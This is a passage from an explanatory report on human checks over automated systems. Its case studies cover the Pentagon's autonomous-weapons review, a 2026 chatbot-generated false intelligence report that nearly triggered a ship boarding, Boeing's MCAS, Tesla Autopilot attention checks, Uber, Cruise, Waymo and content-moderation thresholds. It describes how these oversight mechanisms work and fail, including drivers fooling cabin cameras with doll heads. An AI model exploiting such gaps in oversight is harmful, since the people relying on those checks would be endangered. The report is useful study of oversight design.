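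The directive adds a special review to the normal process for approving weapons. Three senior officials must approve a covered system before formal development begins, and three must approve it before the military fields it (Congressional Research Service, 2026). The Under Secretary for Policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part both times. The third official is the one in charge of research at the first review and the one in charge of acquisition at the second. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the review in cases of "urgent military need."

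In this review, officials approve a weapon, perhaps years before anyone fires it. The review itself does not require the weapon to wait for a person before each shot, so it is not a confirmation step like the one Weapon Safe provides. Officials can still influence whether the weapon has such a step by asking about it while the design is open to change. This could be valuable, since Hawley's main criticism of military procurement is that serious testing with operators comes when the design is nearly finished and there is no time or money to redo it.

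It is unclear how often the review has happened. A Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense in 2019, seven years after the directive appeared, that no weapon had yet been required to undergo it. Either no proposed weapon had met the criteria, or the Pentagon had granted waivers. When DefenseScoop asked again in 2023, the department would not say much. Congress later required the Secretary of Defense to notify the defense committees of any waiver within 30 days, including the reasons for it and its expected duration, according to a summary in AGORA, a collection of AI laws and policies.

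The directive's review was in place from the start for weapons proposed after 2012, but it came nine years after the Patriot shootdowns. In a preface to Hawley's 2017 paper, Paul Scharre, who helped write the Pentagon's policies on autonomous systems between 2008 and 2013, described Patriot's lessons as vital, but he did not say that the shootdowns led to the directive. Without such a statement, labeling the review "added after somebody else's failure" would be a guess.

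The directive is unsettled. On June 5, 2026, President Trump signed a memorandum, NSPM-11. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* says it gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and required a review every year after that. The stated purpose of the yearly review was to keep pace with rapidly changing technology, but the memorandum also aimed to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment," as quoted by the Office of Senator Ruben Gallego.

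A week later Gallego (2026) wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth to ask what would protect troops and allies if the revision sped up fielding, shortened testing or limited how far commanders and operators could exercise judgment over the use of force. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reported that officials were already hurrying to meet the September 3 deadline. It is unclear whether they met it, so the January 2023 version is the latest that can be confirmed.

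The Pentagon had already taken coercive measures against Anthropic in February and March 2026, after the company refused contract changes that would have removed safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. A Senate committee has since approved rules on AI and autonomous weapons. If the Pentagon loosens the review and a weapon that would have faced it then fails, the case will belong under "removed before the failure," as Patriot's automatic mode probably does.

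### The false intelligence report of 2026

A machine's error can start a military operation even when the weapons involved are not automatic. According to an intelligence report that circulated in the US military in the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran, a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons program. Lillis and Cohen (2026) revealed the episode for CNN in September, in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, relying on four anonymous sources.

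Schuler (2026), in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*, writes that an analyst at Special Operations Command gave an AI chatbot intelligence related to a Chinese ship's manifest. The chatbot reportedly combined public information with classified intercepts and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI to turn the result into a standard intelligence report. Aircraft were already in the air and armed personnel were preparing to board when officials looked more closely at the underlying intelligence and stopped the operation. One source said the mistake "almost started a war." CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying.

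A human check prevented harm in this near miss. It is less clear whether the check was a required step or somebody happened to be suspicious, and only a required step can be relied on next time. The officials also had more time than the Tornado's crew, who had seconds, because preparing to board a ship takes long enough for somebody to go back to the evidence.

The second use of AI probably made the error harder to catch, because the standard format apparently made the chatbot's guess look like the work of the usual process. Readers had no obvious reason to treat it differently. Patriot crews had a similar problem, since a false track and a real missile could both reach them as the same kind of target. In both cases, people received a conclusion without the information about its uncertainty that should have come with it.

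Accounts of the episode already differ on who made the mistake. Schuler attributes the false identification to the chatbot, while The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) attributes it to the analyst. Blaming the chatbot suggests a rule that someone must verify a chatbot's findings against the original intelligence before they circulate. Blaming the analyst could end with a reprimand, like the one the Army's board recommended for the Patriot tactical director.

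No such rule appears to have followed so far. The Pentagon has general principles that military AI should be traceable, reliable and governable, and that personnel should exercise appropriate judgment in using it. But CNN found that parts of the military and the intelligence agencies use different systems and safety procedures, with no single standard for verifying AI output. The Pentagon did not respond to CNN's questions.

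## Autopilots and warning systems in aircraft

After the Patriot shootdowns, the US Army added a feature that required operators to consent to each shot. After two Boeing 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, took nearly the opposite approach, requiring changes that made the airplane depend less on how quickly its pilots react. Failures in aviation have often led to more automation, and sometimes to orders to trust it.

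### What MCAS did

The 737 MAX has larger engines than its predecessor, mounted higher and farther forward. Near a stall or in tight turns, the engines made the control column feel lighter than federal rules allow. Boeing therefore added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that tilts the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down and make the column feel heavier. According to the FAA (2020), MCAS worked only with the autopilot off and the wing flaps retracted. It acted without the pilots' approval, an example of management by exception.

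MCAS responded to the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air. The airplane had a sensor for this on each side of the nose, but MCAS used only one on each flight. If that sensor gave a falsely high reading, MCAS could push the nose down unnecessarily. Pilots could stop or reverse the movement with switches on the control wheel. But if the reading stayed high, MCAS pushed again five seconds after they released the switches. Each push added to the last, and after several pushes the pilots could no longer hold the nose up by pulling on the column alone.

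Boeing's first version of MCAS for the 737 MAX could move the stabilizer by at most 0.6 degrees, and only at higher speeds, according to *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure. In March 2016 Boeing extended MCAS to lower speeds and raised the maximum to 2.5 degrees. Boeing had also put an earlier MCAS on an Air Force refueling tanker. That system used at least two sensors, pushed once per activation with limited force, and gave way when the pilot pulled back on the stick. Because the tanker is a different aircraft, its safeguards don't count as removed from the 737 MAX before the failure, but they show that Boeing knew how to build an MCAS that pilots could overpower.

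The 737 MAX had an override from the start. Besides the switches on the wheel, pilots had two cutout switches that disconnected the stabilizer's motor. But most of them didn't know MCAS existed. On the day managers approved the stronger version of MCAS, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737 asked the FAA for permission to leave the system out of the crew manual and training material. The FAA official who agreed didn't know about the redesign, and the committee could not determine whether the Boeing pilot did.

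### What Boeing assumed about pilots

Boeing considered in its safety assessment that MCAS might act when it shouldn't. It rated this hazard "major," which is less severe than "hazardous" or "catastrophic," so it did not have to give MCAS a second sensor.

The rating depended on how Boeing expected pilots to respond, according to the National Transportation Safety Board's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019). Boeing assumed that pilots would readily notice the nose dropping, the column getting heavier or the trim wheel turning, and would act at once. It also assumed that if the movement continued, they would treat it as a "runaway stabilizer," an emergency for which they already had a procedure. FAA guidance allowed these assumptions and presumed that pilots would deal with a runaway stabilizer within four seconds.

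Boeing tested the hazard in a simulator by moving the stabilizer directly. It did not simulate a faulty sensor, which would also have set off the stick shaker (a stall warning that vibrates the control column) and alerts that the captain's and first officer's airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. The simulator pilots therefore had one problem to solve, while the accident crews had several at once and no indication of which came first.

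Boeing also had evidence that four seconds might be too short. In a 2012 simulator session, one of its test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond and found the result "catastrophic." Boeing noted this in at least six internal documents between 2015 and 2018, alongside a typical reaction time of about four seconds, but could find no record of having told the FAA. Although one slow pilot doesn't disprove the typical figure, a safety assessment has to cover slow pilots too, and in this case a slow response could destroy the airplane.

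Boeing's engineers came close to predicting the crashes, but the company relied on pilots to override MCAS if it failed. In December 2015 one engineer asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. In June 2016, after MCAS had repeatedly countered a test pilot's inputs, another asked whether this was a safety issue. A colleague thought it was not, except that a pilot could fight MCAS and end up badly out of trim. A meeting that month concluded that no redesign was needed. Boeing later told the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure that its experts had expected crews to manage with well-understood techniques.

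A Boeing official said much the same to American Airlines pilots in November 2018, after the first crash, describing the trained pilot as "part of the system." A pilots' union official objected that the crew who died hadn't known MCAS was on the airplane.

### The two crashes

The failure first appeared on a flight that landed safely. In October 2018 a mechanic fitted a Lion Air 737 MAX with a replacement sensor that read about 20 degrees too high, and on the next flight MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down. An off-duty pilot in the cockpit's spare seat recognized what was happening, and the crew used the cutout switches. In the maintenance log, the captain reported several alerts but didn't mention using the switches.

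The next crew took off from Jakarta on October 29 without that information. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times in about six minutes. The pilots countered each push until the last few, which they only partly reversed, and all 189 people on board died.

The FAA concluded from the earlier flight that an average crew with no prior knowledge could identify the problem and handle it with existing procedures. That one success was weak evidence, since the crew had a third pilot to help. On November 7 the FAA issued an emergency order telling crews in this situation to use the cutout switches and leave them off for the rest of the flight. The FAA also told Boeing to fix the software, but until the fix was ready, safety depended on crews using the switches.

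On March 10, 2019, the same kind of failure struck Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 shortly after takeoff. The crew discussed the cutout switches and apparently used them, but the airplane was already out of trim, so they had to keep pulling on the column to stay level. Based on the flight data, the switches appear to have been on again about half a minute before impact. MCAS pushed the nose down again, the airplane dived, and all 157 people on board died. The order required crews to leave the switches off, which this crew had not done, but they had found the right override and couldn't recover with it. The FAA grounded the fleet three days after the crash.

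The NTSB found that the pilots' responses on all three flights, including the one that landed, did not match Boeing's assumptions. Some commentators blamed the pilots or the airlines' maintenance. Both may have mattered, since one of the three crews saved the airplane.

### What the FAA required in 2020

The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2020), a binding order published that November, replaced the emergency order of 2018. Together with new training requirements, it let the 737 MAX return to service with these changes:

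| Change | Effect | Human check? |
|---|---|---|
| MCAS compares both sensors | It stays off if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees | No |
| One activation per event | It cannot push again until the angle of attack has fallen | No |
| Limit on stabilizer movement | Pilots can still control the nose with the column alone | Yes, it makes the override usable |
| Cross-check between flight computers | Erroneous stabilizer commands are shut down | No |
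| Sensor-disagreement alert on every airplane | Pilots learn that one reading is wrong | No, it only informs them |
| New procedures and pilot training | Pilots learn what MCAS does and how to respond | Yes, they support the override |

After these changes, MCAS still activates without pilot confirmation. The override was present from the start, but Boeing only later added the limit that lets pilots overpower MCAS. The engineers warned of the danger in their emails but, as far as the record shows, did not recommend this limit, so "warned but not adopted" would be too strong a description of it.

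The FAA now requires that safe flight not depend on how quickly the crew carries out an emergency procedure after any foreseeable failure of the stabilizer system. This reverses the idea that the pilot is the backup. For a failure that unfolds in seconds, this rule is probably better than any warning or requirement for human approval.

In September 2019, the NTSB urged the FAA to go further. Its seven recommendations included reviewing the same assumptions on other airliners and developing better ways to test how pilots respond to failures. The FAA and industry had already reported in a joint 2002 study that the methods for predicting people's responses to failures needed improvement. "Warned but not adopted" fits this part of the case better, although what was missing was a way to test a human check, rather than the check itself.

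### Warnings for the crew

On December 1, 1974, TWA flight 514 was approaching Dulles airport near Washington through cloud when it hit a mountain about 25 miles short of the runway, killing all 92 people on board. The FAA's *Boeing 727-231*, a case study of the accident, traces the crash to a misunderstanding. A controller cleared the flight for its approach when it was 44 miles out, without giving a minimum altitude. The crew took this as permission to descend to 1,800 feet, although their chart showed a minimum of 3,400 feet there. They expected the controller to warn them about high ground, while the controller expected them to avoid it themselves.

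Ground-proximity warning systems already existed when TWA 514 crashed, but most airliners didn't have one. The system uses a radio altimeter to measure height above the ground directly below, and sounds a spoken alarm if the ground is getting closer too fast. TWA 514 had only a simple altitude alarm, which sounded too late. The NTSB believed that a ground-proximity warning system would have prevented the crash. After the crash, the FAA required all US airlines to install one by December 1975.

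The warning system was added late, and it monitors the people and leaves the decision to them, so it isn't a human check on a machine. The FAA also required controllers to state altitude restrictions for this type of approach and gave them new software that alerted them when an aircraft strayed from its expected altitude.

The original warning system gave pilots little time when the ground rose steeply, because its altimeter measured height only above the ground directly below. In 1995 an American Airlines jet flew into a mountain near Cali, Colombia, with its warning system working normally, and only four of the 163 people on board survived. The original system had become mandatory only after a disaster, and the Cali crash likewise prompted the FAA to require a newer one that compares the airplane's position with a terrain map to detect high ground ahead.

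Accidents of this type have fallen from one in every three million flights to fewer than one in 20 million. The FAA credits the two generations of warning systems with much of the decline, but also credits clearer charts and procedures, so how much the warnings contributed is uncertain.

In July 2002, a passenger jet and a cargo jet collided over Überlingen, Germany. Both carried collision-avoidance computers, which coordinate by radio so that one aircraft climbs while the other descends. The passenger jet's computer instructed its crew to climb, but they followed an air traffic controller's instruction to descend. The cargo crew also descended, as their own computer instructed. International rules afterwards strengthened the instruction to rely on automation, making clear that crews should follow the computer's instructions when they conflict with a controller's.

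The rule in effect took away the controller's power to override the computer, though pilots still flew the maneuver themselves. This made sense because the controller couldn't see the computers' instructions, and the system works only if both crews follow them. MCAS deserved that trust much less, because it acted on a single sensor while the pilots could see from the other instruments that something was wrong.

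### The near miss before TWA 514

Six weeks before the TWA crash, a United Airlines crew made the same mistake on the same approach, descending to 1,800 feet about 25 miles out, but they missed the mountain and landed safely. They realized their mistake when they reviewed the approach afterwards, and reported it through United's new internal safety program, which accepted anonymous reports. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's pilots.

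Accounts differ on what the FAA knew. The FAA case study says that United didn't report the event outside its own system, while NASA ASRS's *From There to Here, With Your Support* (1996) says that the FAA was notified. Both may be partly right, because the case study also says that United contacted the FAA's control tower at Dulles. United and the tower agreed that controllers would give this clearance about 30 miles out and monitor flights on radar when they could. Yet TWA 514 received its clearance 44 miles out, and its controller did not monitor the descent. The local agreement was evidently not enough, and there was no established channel for warning other airlines.

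The FAA announced a national reporting program in May 1975. Pilots and controllers had little reason to report their mistakes to the agency that could punish them, so the FAA asked NASA, a neutral party, to collect and analyze the reports. The Aviation Safety Reporting System began operating in April 1976. The FAA pays for it and is not allowed to use the reports in enforcement actions.

The system is a form of after-the-fact review, and it was added late. Airlines had tried the idea before the TWA crash, but according to the Flight Safety Foundation's *'Inadequacies and … a Misunderstanding'*, that accident prompted its wider use. Governments, airlines and manufacturers later set up scores of reporting systems.

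### Whether reporting prevents accidents

In its first 20 years, the system processed more than 338,000 reports and issued more than 2,500 alerts, about one for every 135 reports. Alerts from 1996 concerned an ambiguous taxiway sign in Louisiana, a failed autopilot gyroscope on a Boeing 747 and unnecessary ground-proximity warnings near a California airport. People can fix hazards like these before anyone dies. The alert about unnecessary warnings is especially useful because pilots who hear too many false alarms may start to ignore real ones.

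NASA says its Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) has "without any doubt" saved lives. That is plausible, but NASA runs the system, and the totals count alerts rather than repairs or accidents avoided. Tracking a sample of alerts to see who acted on them and whether the hazard went away would provide stronger evidence, though it would still be hard to show that a particular crash would otherwise have happened.

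The 737 MAX case shows two limits of reporting. People can report only what they recognize, and the Lion Air captain listed the alerts but did not mention the stabilizer or the switches that had stopped it. Even a full report would have helped only if it had reached the next crew by the following morning, and a maintenance log is better suited to that than a national database.

The other limit is that designers may not use the reports they have. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure cites CNN's finding that the FAA had received at least 216 reports since 2004 of angle-of-attack sensors that had failed or needed repair, replacement or adjustment. The FAA knew before it certified the 737 MAX that these sensors were fragile. Boeing still let MCAS rely on one of them at a time, because it assumed in its safety assessment that pilots would catch the error.

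## Driver monitoring and safety operators in cars

Like Boeing with the 737 MAX, makers of partly automated cars have relied on a person to catch the system's mistakes. The car steers, accelerates and brakes, while the driver has to watch the road and take over when something goes wrong. People find it hard to stay alert when they have little to do, so carmakers check that drivers are paying attention. For years Tesla's check was too easy to pass, and people died in crashes where the driver had passed it. Developers of fully driverless cars have to decide when to remove the safety operator.

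### Tesla's Autopilot before the recall

Tesla's Autopilot combines cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the car ahead, with Autosteer, which keeps the car in its lane. The driver has to supervise it constantly. For a long time, Autopilot checked for this by measuring small forces on the steering wheel, which suggest that somebody is holding it.

On May 7, 2016, a Tesla Model S on Autopilot drove into the side of a truck crossing a highway near Williston, Florida, killing the car's driver. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents, found that Autopilot had been on for 37 minutes of the trip and had detected the driver's hands on the wheel for only 25 seconds. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates car safety and can force recalls, closed its own inquiry in January 2017 without finding a defect. In September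 2017 the NTSB asked Tesla and five other carmakers to develop better ways of sensing whether a driver is engaged. A hand on the wheel is weak evidence of engagement, because the driver may be looking at something else.

More fatal crashes followed. In March 2018 a Model X on Autopilot hit a highway barrier in Mountain View, California, while its driver was probably playing a game on a phone. A year later a Model 3 on Autopilot hit another crossing truck, in Delray Beach, Florida. In February 2020 the NTSB complained that Tesla was the only one of the six carmakers that had not formally responded to its recommendation.

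Tesla began using the cabin camera to monitor Autopilot drivers in May 2021. For the 2016 crash, this check counts as "added late." For the deaths of 2018 and 2019, "warned but not adopted" fits better, because the NTSB had by then asked in writing for a better check. The NTSB had not specifically asked for a camera, but Model 3s had carried one since 2017, so Tesla already had the hardware in many cars.

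### What the federal investigation found

The federal investigation that led to the recall began on August 13, 2021, according to Teslarati's *Tesla Autopilot investigation closed, recall query opened*. Crashes at emergency scenes prompted it. NHTSA upgraded the investigation in June 2022 and eventually reviewed 956 crashes in which Autopilot was allegedly in use.

NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024), the summary that closed the investigation, sets aside about half of these, 489 crashes. In some, another driver was at fault or Autopilot was off, and in others there was too little data to judge. The investigators sorted the remaining 467 into three groups:

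| Type of crash | Crashes | Fatal crashes |
|---|---|---|
| The front of the Tesla hit a vehicle, person or object in its path | 211 | 13 |
| The Tesla lost its grip, for example on a wet road | 145 | 0 |
| The driver switched off Autosteer by accident and the car left its lane | 111 | 0 |

All the deaths in these groups occurred in the first group, where attention matters most. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) explains how investigators judged whether the drivers had been watching. For 109 of the front collisions, they could measure how long the hazard would have been visible to an attentive driver. It would have been visible for at least five seconds in 59 of them, including 19 in which it would have been visible for more than ten. At 65 miles an hour, a car covers nearly 500 feet in five seconds. Investigators could also reconstruct the driver's actions in 135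 crashes. In 82 percent of these, the driver either never braked or braked less than a second before impact.

These drivers had met Autopilot's requirements for showing attention, so the check was working as Tesla had designed it, but it passed people who weren't watching the road. In July 2023 a Model Y in Warrenton, Virginia, hit the side of a turning tractor-trailer that an attentive driver would have seen in time. The crash was fatal and closely resembled the one in Florida seven years earlier.

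The third group of crashes involves drivers overriding Autosteer. If a driver turned the wheel firmly enough, Autosteer switched off but cruise control maintained the car's speed, so a driver who hadn't noticed could let it drift out of the lane. NHTSA examined 55 of these crashes in detail, and 43 happened within five seconds of the override. Autopilot also resisted the driver's steering. Competing systems that the agency tested let the driver steer, paused their lane-keeping and then resumed it without further action by the driver. Tesla's design therefore discouraged drivers from taking part in the driving, although their supervision was supposed to keep the system safe.

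The crash counts don't give a rate. Tesla learns of crashes remotely, but mostly only when an airbag or similar device deploys, and airbags deploy in just 18 percent of crashes reported to the police. Other carmakers rely mainly on customers to report crashes, so comparing raw totals would be unfair to Tesla. NHTSA says it did not rely on such a comparison and also looked at the circumstances of each crash, such as how long the hazard was visible. This is a sound way to show that drivers weren't watching, but it can't show whether they would have crashed less often without Autopilot.

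The agency concluded that Tesla had combined a weak attention check with a system that did a lot of the driving and was easy to turn on. It identified at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse by the driver appears to have played a role. Calling the misuse foreseeable puts part of the responsibility on Tesla, since a manufacturer can design for misuse it can foresee.

### The recall of December 2023

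On December 12, 2023, Tesla recalled 2,031,220 cars in the United States, covering every model with any version of Autopilot. The company conceded that Autopilot's controls "may be insufficient to prevent driver misuse." But it did not accept NHTSA's analysis and said it was recalling the cars to resolve the investigation.

Tesla has long claimed that its drivers crash less often with Autopilot on than with it off. The crash rates it publishes are weak evidence for this because they typically include only crashes in which an airbag or similar device deploys, and because people use Autopilot mostly on highways, where there are fewer crashes per mile.

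Owners got the fix as a software update. In a letter to Tesla, NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024), the agency describes its five parts:

| Problem | Remedy |
|---|---|
| Drivers lose track of which features are on | An optional setting turns Autopilot on with a single pull of the lever. With this setting, steering by hand switches off the cruise control as well as Autosteer, so the car slows noticeably |
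| Drivers can use Autopilot off the highway | The attention check becomes stricter as the car approaches traffic lights and stop signs |
| Drivers stop paying attention as soon as Autopilot is on | The car monitors the driver more closely in the first moments |
| Drivers stop paying attention later in the trip | Autopilot locks the driver out for a week after three or five forced shutdowns, depending on whether the car has a cabin camera |
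| Warnings are hard to see | Text is larger and sits higher on the screen, in the Model 3 and Model Y only |

The first part makes an override clearer to the driver, and the other four strengthen the attention check or its warnings. None is a confirmation step. The lockout is probably the most forceful, because it gives drivers a reason to pay attention before anything goes wrong. But it applies only when the car detects inattention, so it can't do much about a driver who keeps a hand on the wheel and watches a video undetected by the camera.

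### The inquiry into the remedy

NHTSA closed its investigation on April 25, 2024, and the same day opened another into whether the remedy worked. Its *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) cites 20 crashes in cars that already had the fix, with no recorded injuries. Nine were front collisions, six involved a loss of grip and five followed an accidental override, so all three types of crash had continued.

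It is hard to judge the fix from twenty crashes in about four months without knowing how far the cars had driven. NHTSA asked Tesla for weekly mileage with Autopilot on, split between cars with and without the fix, which would allow their crash rates to be compared.

The agency had other doubts about the fix. When its test center covered the cabin camera, it found no difference between the old and new software in when the warnings began. The single-pull setting was off by default in cars that received the fix by update, and drivers could change it even while driving. Tesla had also changed the sensitivity of the closer monitoring that follows activation and the period over which it measures attention. A carmaker can use software updates to add a check to two million cars within weeks and to loosen it just as quickly.

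NHTSA also wanted to know why Tesla had released two related updates outside the recall, one to reduce skidding on wet roads and one to reduce certain crashes in turn lanes. Fixes delivered this way can still help drivers, but they make it harder to tell which changes reduced crashes and whether Tesla regarded the original behavior as a defect.

By January 2026 Tesla had installed the recall software on 2,007,492 cars, nearly 99 percent of those recalled, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). This figure does not measure whether the software works. NHTSA does not appear to have published a conclusion on that question, more than two and a half years after it began asking.

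SentiSense's *Shanahan Crash and NHTSA Escalation Renew Scrutiny of Tesla Autopilot* reports that in March 2026 the agency moved a separate investigation, covering about 3.2 million Teslas, to the stage that usually precedes a recall. It concerns whether the cars warn drivers adequately when glare, fog or dust limits what their cameras can see. In February 2026, a federal judge in Miami upheld a $243 million verdict over a death in a 2019 Autopilot crash. The jury had assigned Tesla a third of the blame, and Tesla has appealed.

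NHTSA had also noted that the name "Autopilot" suggests a car that doesn't need its driver, while competitors use words such as "assist." Tesla dropped the name from its marketing in California after an order from the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which confirmed the change on February 17, 2026 (The Register, *Tesla drops 'Autopilot' branding in California after DMV order*, 2026).

### The same check, five years later in China

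In August 2026 Tesla recalled 2,740,642 cars built in China because they did not warn drivers who looked away from the road, according to Global Times' *Tesla to recall 3 million EVs in China over door-handle risk* (2026). An update will add cabin-camera monitoring to the existing steering-wheel check. American drivers began getting camera monitoring in 2021.

Concerns about privacy and data security may have caused part of the delay. Hilotin writes in *Tesla recalls 2.74 million China-built Model 3 and Y EVs* that Tesla said in 2021 it had not activated cabin cameras in cars for the Chinese market, amid concern over how companies might collect and use the data. A camera that watches the driver is more intrusive than a sensor in the wheel, and regulators may reasonably hesitate to require one. But the NTSB's recommendation and the American crashes were public, so Tesla and the Chinese authorities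 had ample warning that the steering-wheel check was inadequate.

Drivers can also fool cameras. Hilotin describes reports of Chinese drivers who put cheap plastic doll heads near the mirror so that the camera would detect a face looking forward. Deliberate evasion is a different problem from inattention, and a larger warning on the screen will not solve it.

### Uber's missing second operator

A test driver is supposed to supervise a car better than an ordinary owner would, because supervising is the test driver's job. Uber's self-driving program first put two people in each car, then cut this to one in the autumn of 2017.

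On March 18, 2018, an Uber automated test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The NTSB found that the software had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. It kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object and discarded her earlier positions each time, so it never correctly predicted her path. It registered an imminent collision only 1.2 seconds before the impact. Uber had programmed the car to wait one second before braking hard, to avoid reacting to false alarms, and had disabled Volvo's built-in emergency braking. The safety operator, who was the last safeguard, had been looking at a phone.

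This is a clear case of a check "removed before the failure." Failures in testing normally don't count here, but this one does because Uber was testing its cars on public roads and the failure killed somebody who had no part in the test.

It is less certain that a second operator would have saved Herzberg. That person's main job was to record how the system behaved, which could also mean looking at a screen. Still, an operator is less likely to watch a phone for long with a colleague in the next seat. Uber also had a camera facing the operator, but its managers rarely reviewed the footage. The NTSB concluded that removing the second operator had worsened the effects of this poor oversight.

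Uber stopped testing on public roads after the crash. When it resumed in Pittsburgh in December 2018, it again put two people in each car, and it monitored their attention in real time instead of relying on later reviews, which managers had neglected. It also left on Volvo's emergency braking, which needs no human input and might have helped Herzberg more than either of the other changes.

Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber, but the operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. The individual blame fell on the last person who could have intervened, as it did with the Patriot officer whom the Army's board wanted to reprimand.

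### Cruise and the empty driver's seat

On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car braked hard but hit her too, and stopped. It then tried to pull over, as its designers had intended after some collisions, and dragged her about 20 feet. The software had misclassified the crash as a side impact and had not detected that she was under the car. Most human drivers would have known that they had just hit somebody in front of them and would have looked before driving on, though some panic or flee.

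California's DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on October 24, saying that the cars were unsafe and that the company had misrepresented safety information. Cruise then halted its driverless cars across the country. It recalled 950 of them to change the software so that a car would stay where it was after a crash like this one. Cruise returned to public roads in 2024 with people behind the wheel. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business that December, before Cruise had resumed driverless rides.

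Cruise's cars had carried safety drivers in earlier years, so Cruise, like Uber, had technically removed a human supervisor before its failure. But Uber removed one of two supervisors from a system that still needed supervising, while Cruise had regulators' permission to operate without a driver, which was the purpose of its product. The mistake was judging that the software was ready for that.

On September 3, 2026, Tesla began commercial service in Austin, Texas, with a few of its Cybercabs, which have no driver, steering wheel or brake pedal. A passenger who sees trouble coming has no conventional controls to take over. The same day, NHTSA opened an audit of how Tesla had certified that the car meets federal safety standards, which it announced in *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026).

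### Waymo's freeway ban

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, runs driverless taxis in 15 American metropolitan areas. It began offering freeway rides around San Francisco, Los Angeles and Phoenix in 2025, and later in Miami and Austin. In May 2026 it paused the freeway rides because its cars had been driving into construction zones. In June it filed a federal recall report describing more than a dozen such cases on closed stretches of freeway, and it resumed the rides later in the year, according to Potter in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*.

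On November 5, three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on U.S. Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day another tried to get past highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic in San Francisco, and an officer had to swerve in front of it. On November 11 California's DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from all the state's freeways. The DMV cited an "imminent hazard to public safety" from repeated incursions into areas with workers and equipment, as quoted in Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). The ban will last until Waymo shows it has taken effective corrective action.

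The DMV was concerned partly because it found the hazard despite corrective actions and restrictions already in place, Paoletto (2026) reports in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*. Waymo said the incidents on Route 101 caused no injuries or collisions. It voluntarily suspended freeway rides in its other markets while it evaluated its performance, but continued its rides on city streets as normal.

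The ban limits where the system may operate but doesn't add a human check. Waymo is still testing on freeways with trained specialists behind the wheel, though, so in effect a person who can override the system has returned to that part of its operation. The authorities responded earlier than in most of the cases described so far, intervening after near misses and before any car had hit a construction worker, although Waymo had already had one chance to fix the problem.

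### What the demand for a driver could cost

Waymo calculates that its cars were involved in 82 percent fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have been over the same distance. It puts the difference at 841 crashes over 271 million driverless miles (Loupia, 2026, *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus*). That works out to roughly 185 injury crashes, compared with about 1,025 for human drivers, a difference of about three per million miles.

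This is the company's own analysis, and the result depends on which human drivers it chooses for comparison. An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research group funded by insurers, also found that Waymo's cars crashed less often than human drivers. Over roughly 50 million miles, Waymo had 1.28 crashes per million miles, 68 percent below the human rate of 4.06, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). This percentage isn't directly comparable with Waymo's own, which covers only crashes with injuries. Hughes (2026), in *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers If You Squint*, also cautions that crash data are much harder to sort through for driverless cars than for human drivers. Still, only a very large error would erase a gap of this size.

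So a rule that put a human back in charge of every Waymo ride could easily cause more injuries than it prevented. Even a safety operator who only supervises the software would make rides more expensive, and some passengers would go back to driving themselves. The operator might also not be watching the road, as happened in Tempe.

The average is much weaker evidence about freeways. Waymo opened them to passengers only recently, so most of the 271 million miles were probably on city streets. A car that is safer than people overall can still handle some situations much worse, and closed construction zones seem to be one of them. A freeway-only ban preserves most of Waymo's safety benefit and keeps the cars away from road workers until the company can show that its second fix works better than its first.

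## Human reviewers in content moderation

No workforce could read everything that people post on Facebook or YouTube, so large platforms let software make most moderation decisions and give people a small share of them. Moderation can fail by leaving up scams and terrorist propaganda or by silencing people who broke no rule. Platforms have also tended to cut human checks as their software improved. Facebook in 2016 and YouTube in 2020 both took people out of the process before things went wrong.

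### How a post reaches a reviewer

Moderation usually starts with a classifier, a program trained on posts that people have labeled. It gives each new post a score that estimates how likely the post is to break a rule. The platform sets two score thresholds. Software removes posts above the higher one, posts between the two go to a human reviewer, and the rest stay up. If a user appeals a removal, a person may review it.

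Human reviewers can check a post before it is removed, as a confirmation step, or after the fact on appeal, when they can usually restore it. YouTube says it does both. In most cases, its software only flags a video to a trained reviewer, who decides before anything happens to it, and a person also reviews appeals.

A small invented example shows how much depends on the thresholds. Suppose a classifier scores 10,000 posts, of which 300 break the rules:

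| Score | Posts | Posts that break the rules |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 or higher | 100 | 95 |
| 0.80 to 0.95 | 100 | 70 |
| 0.50 to 0.80 | 300 | 90 |
| Below 0.50 | 9,500 | 45 |

If reviewers never make mistakes, four possible settings give these results:

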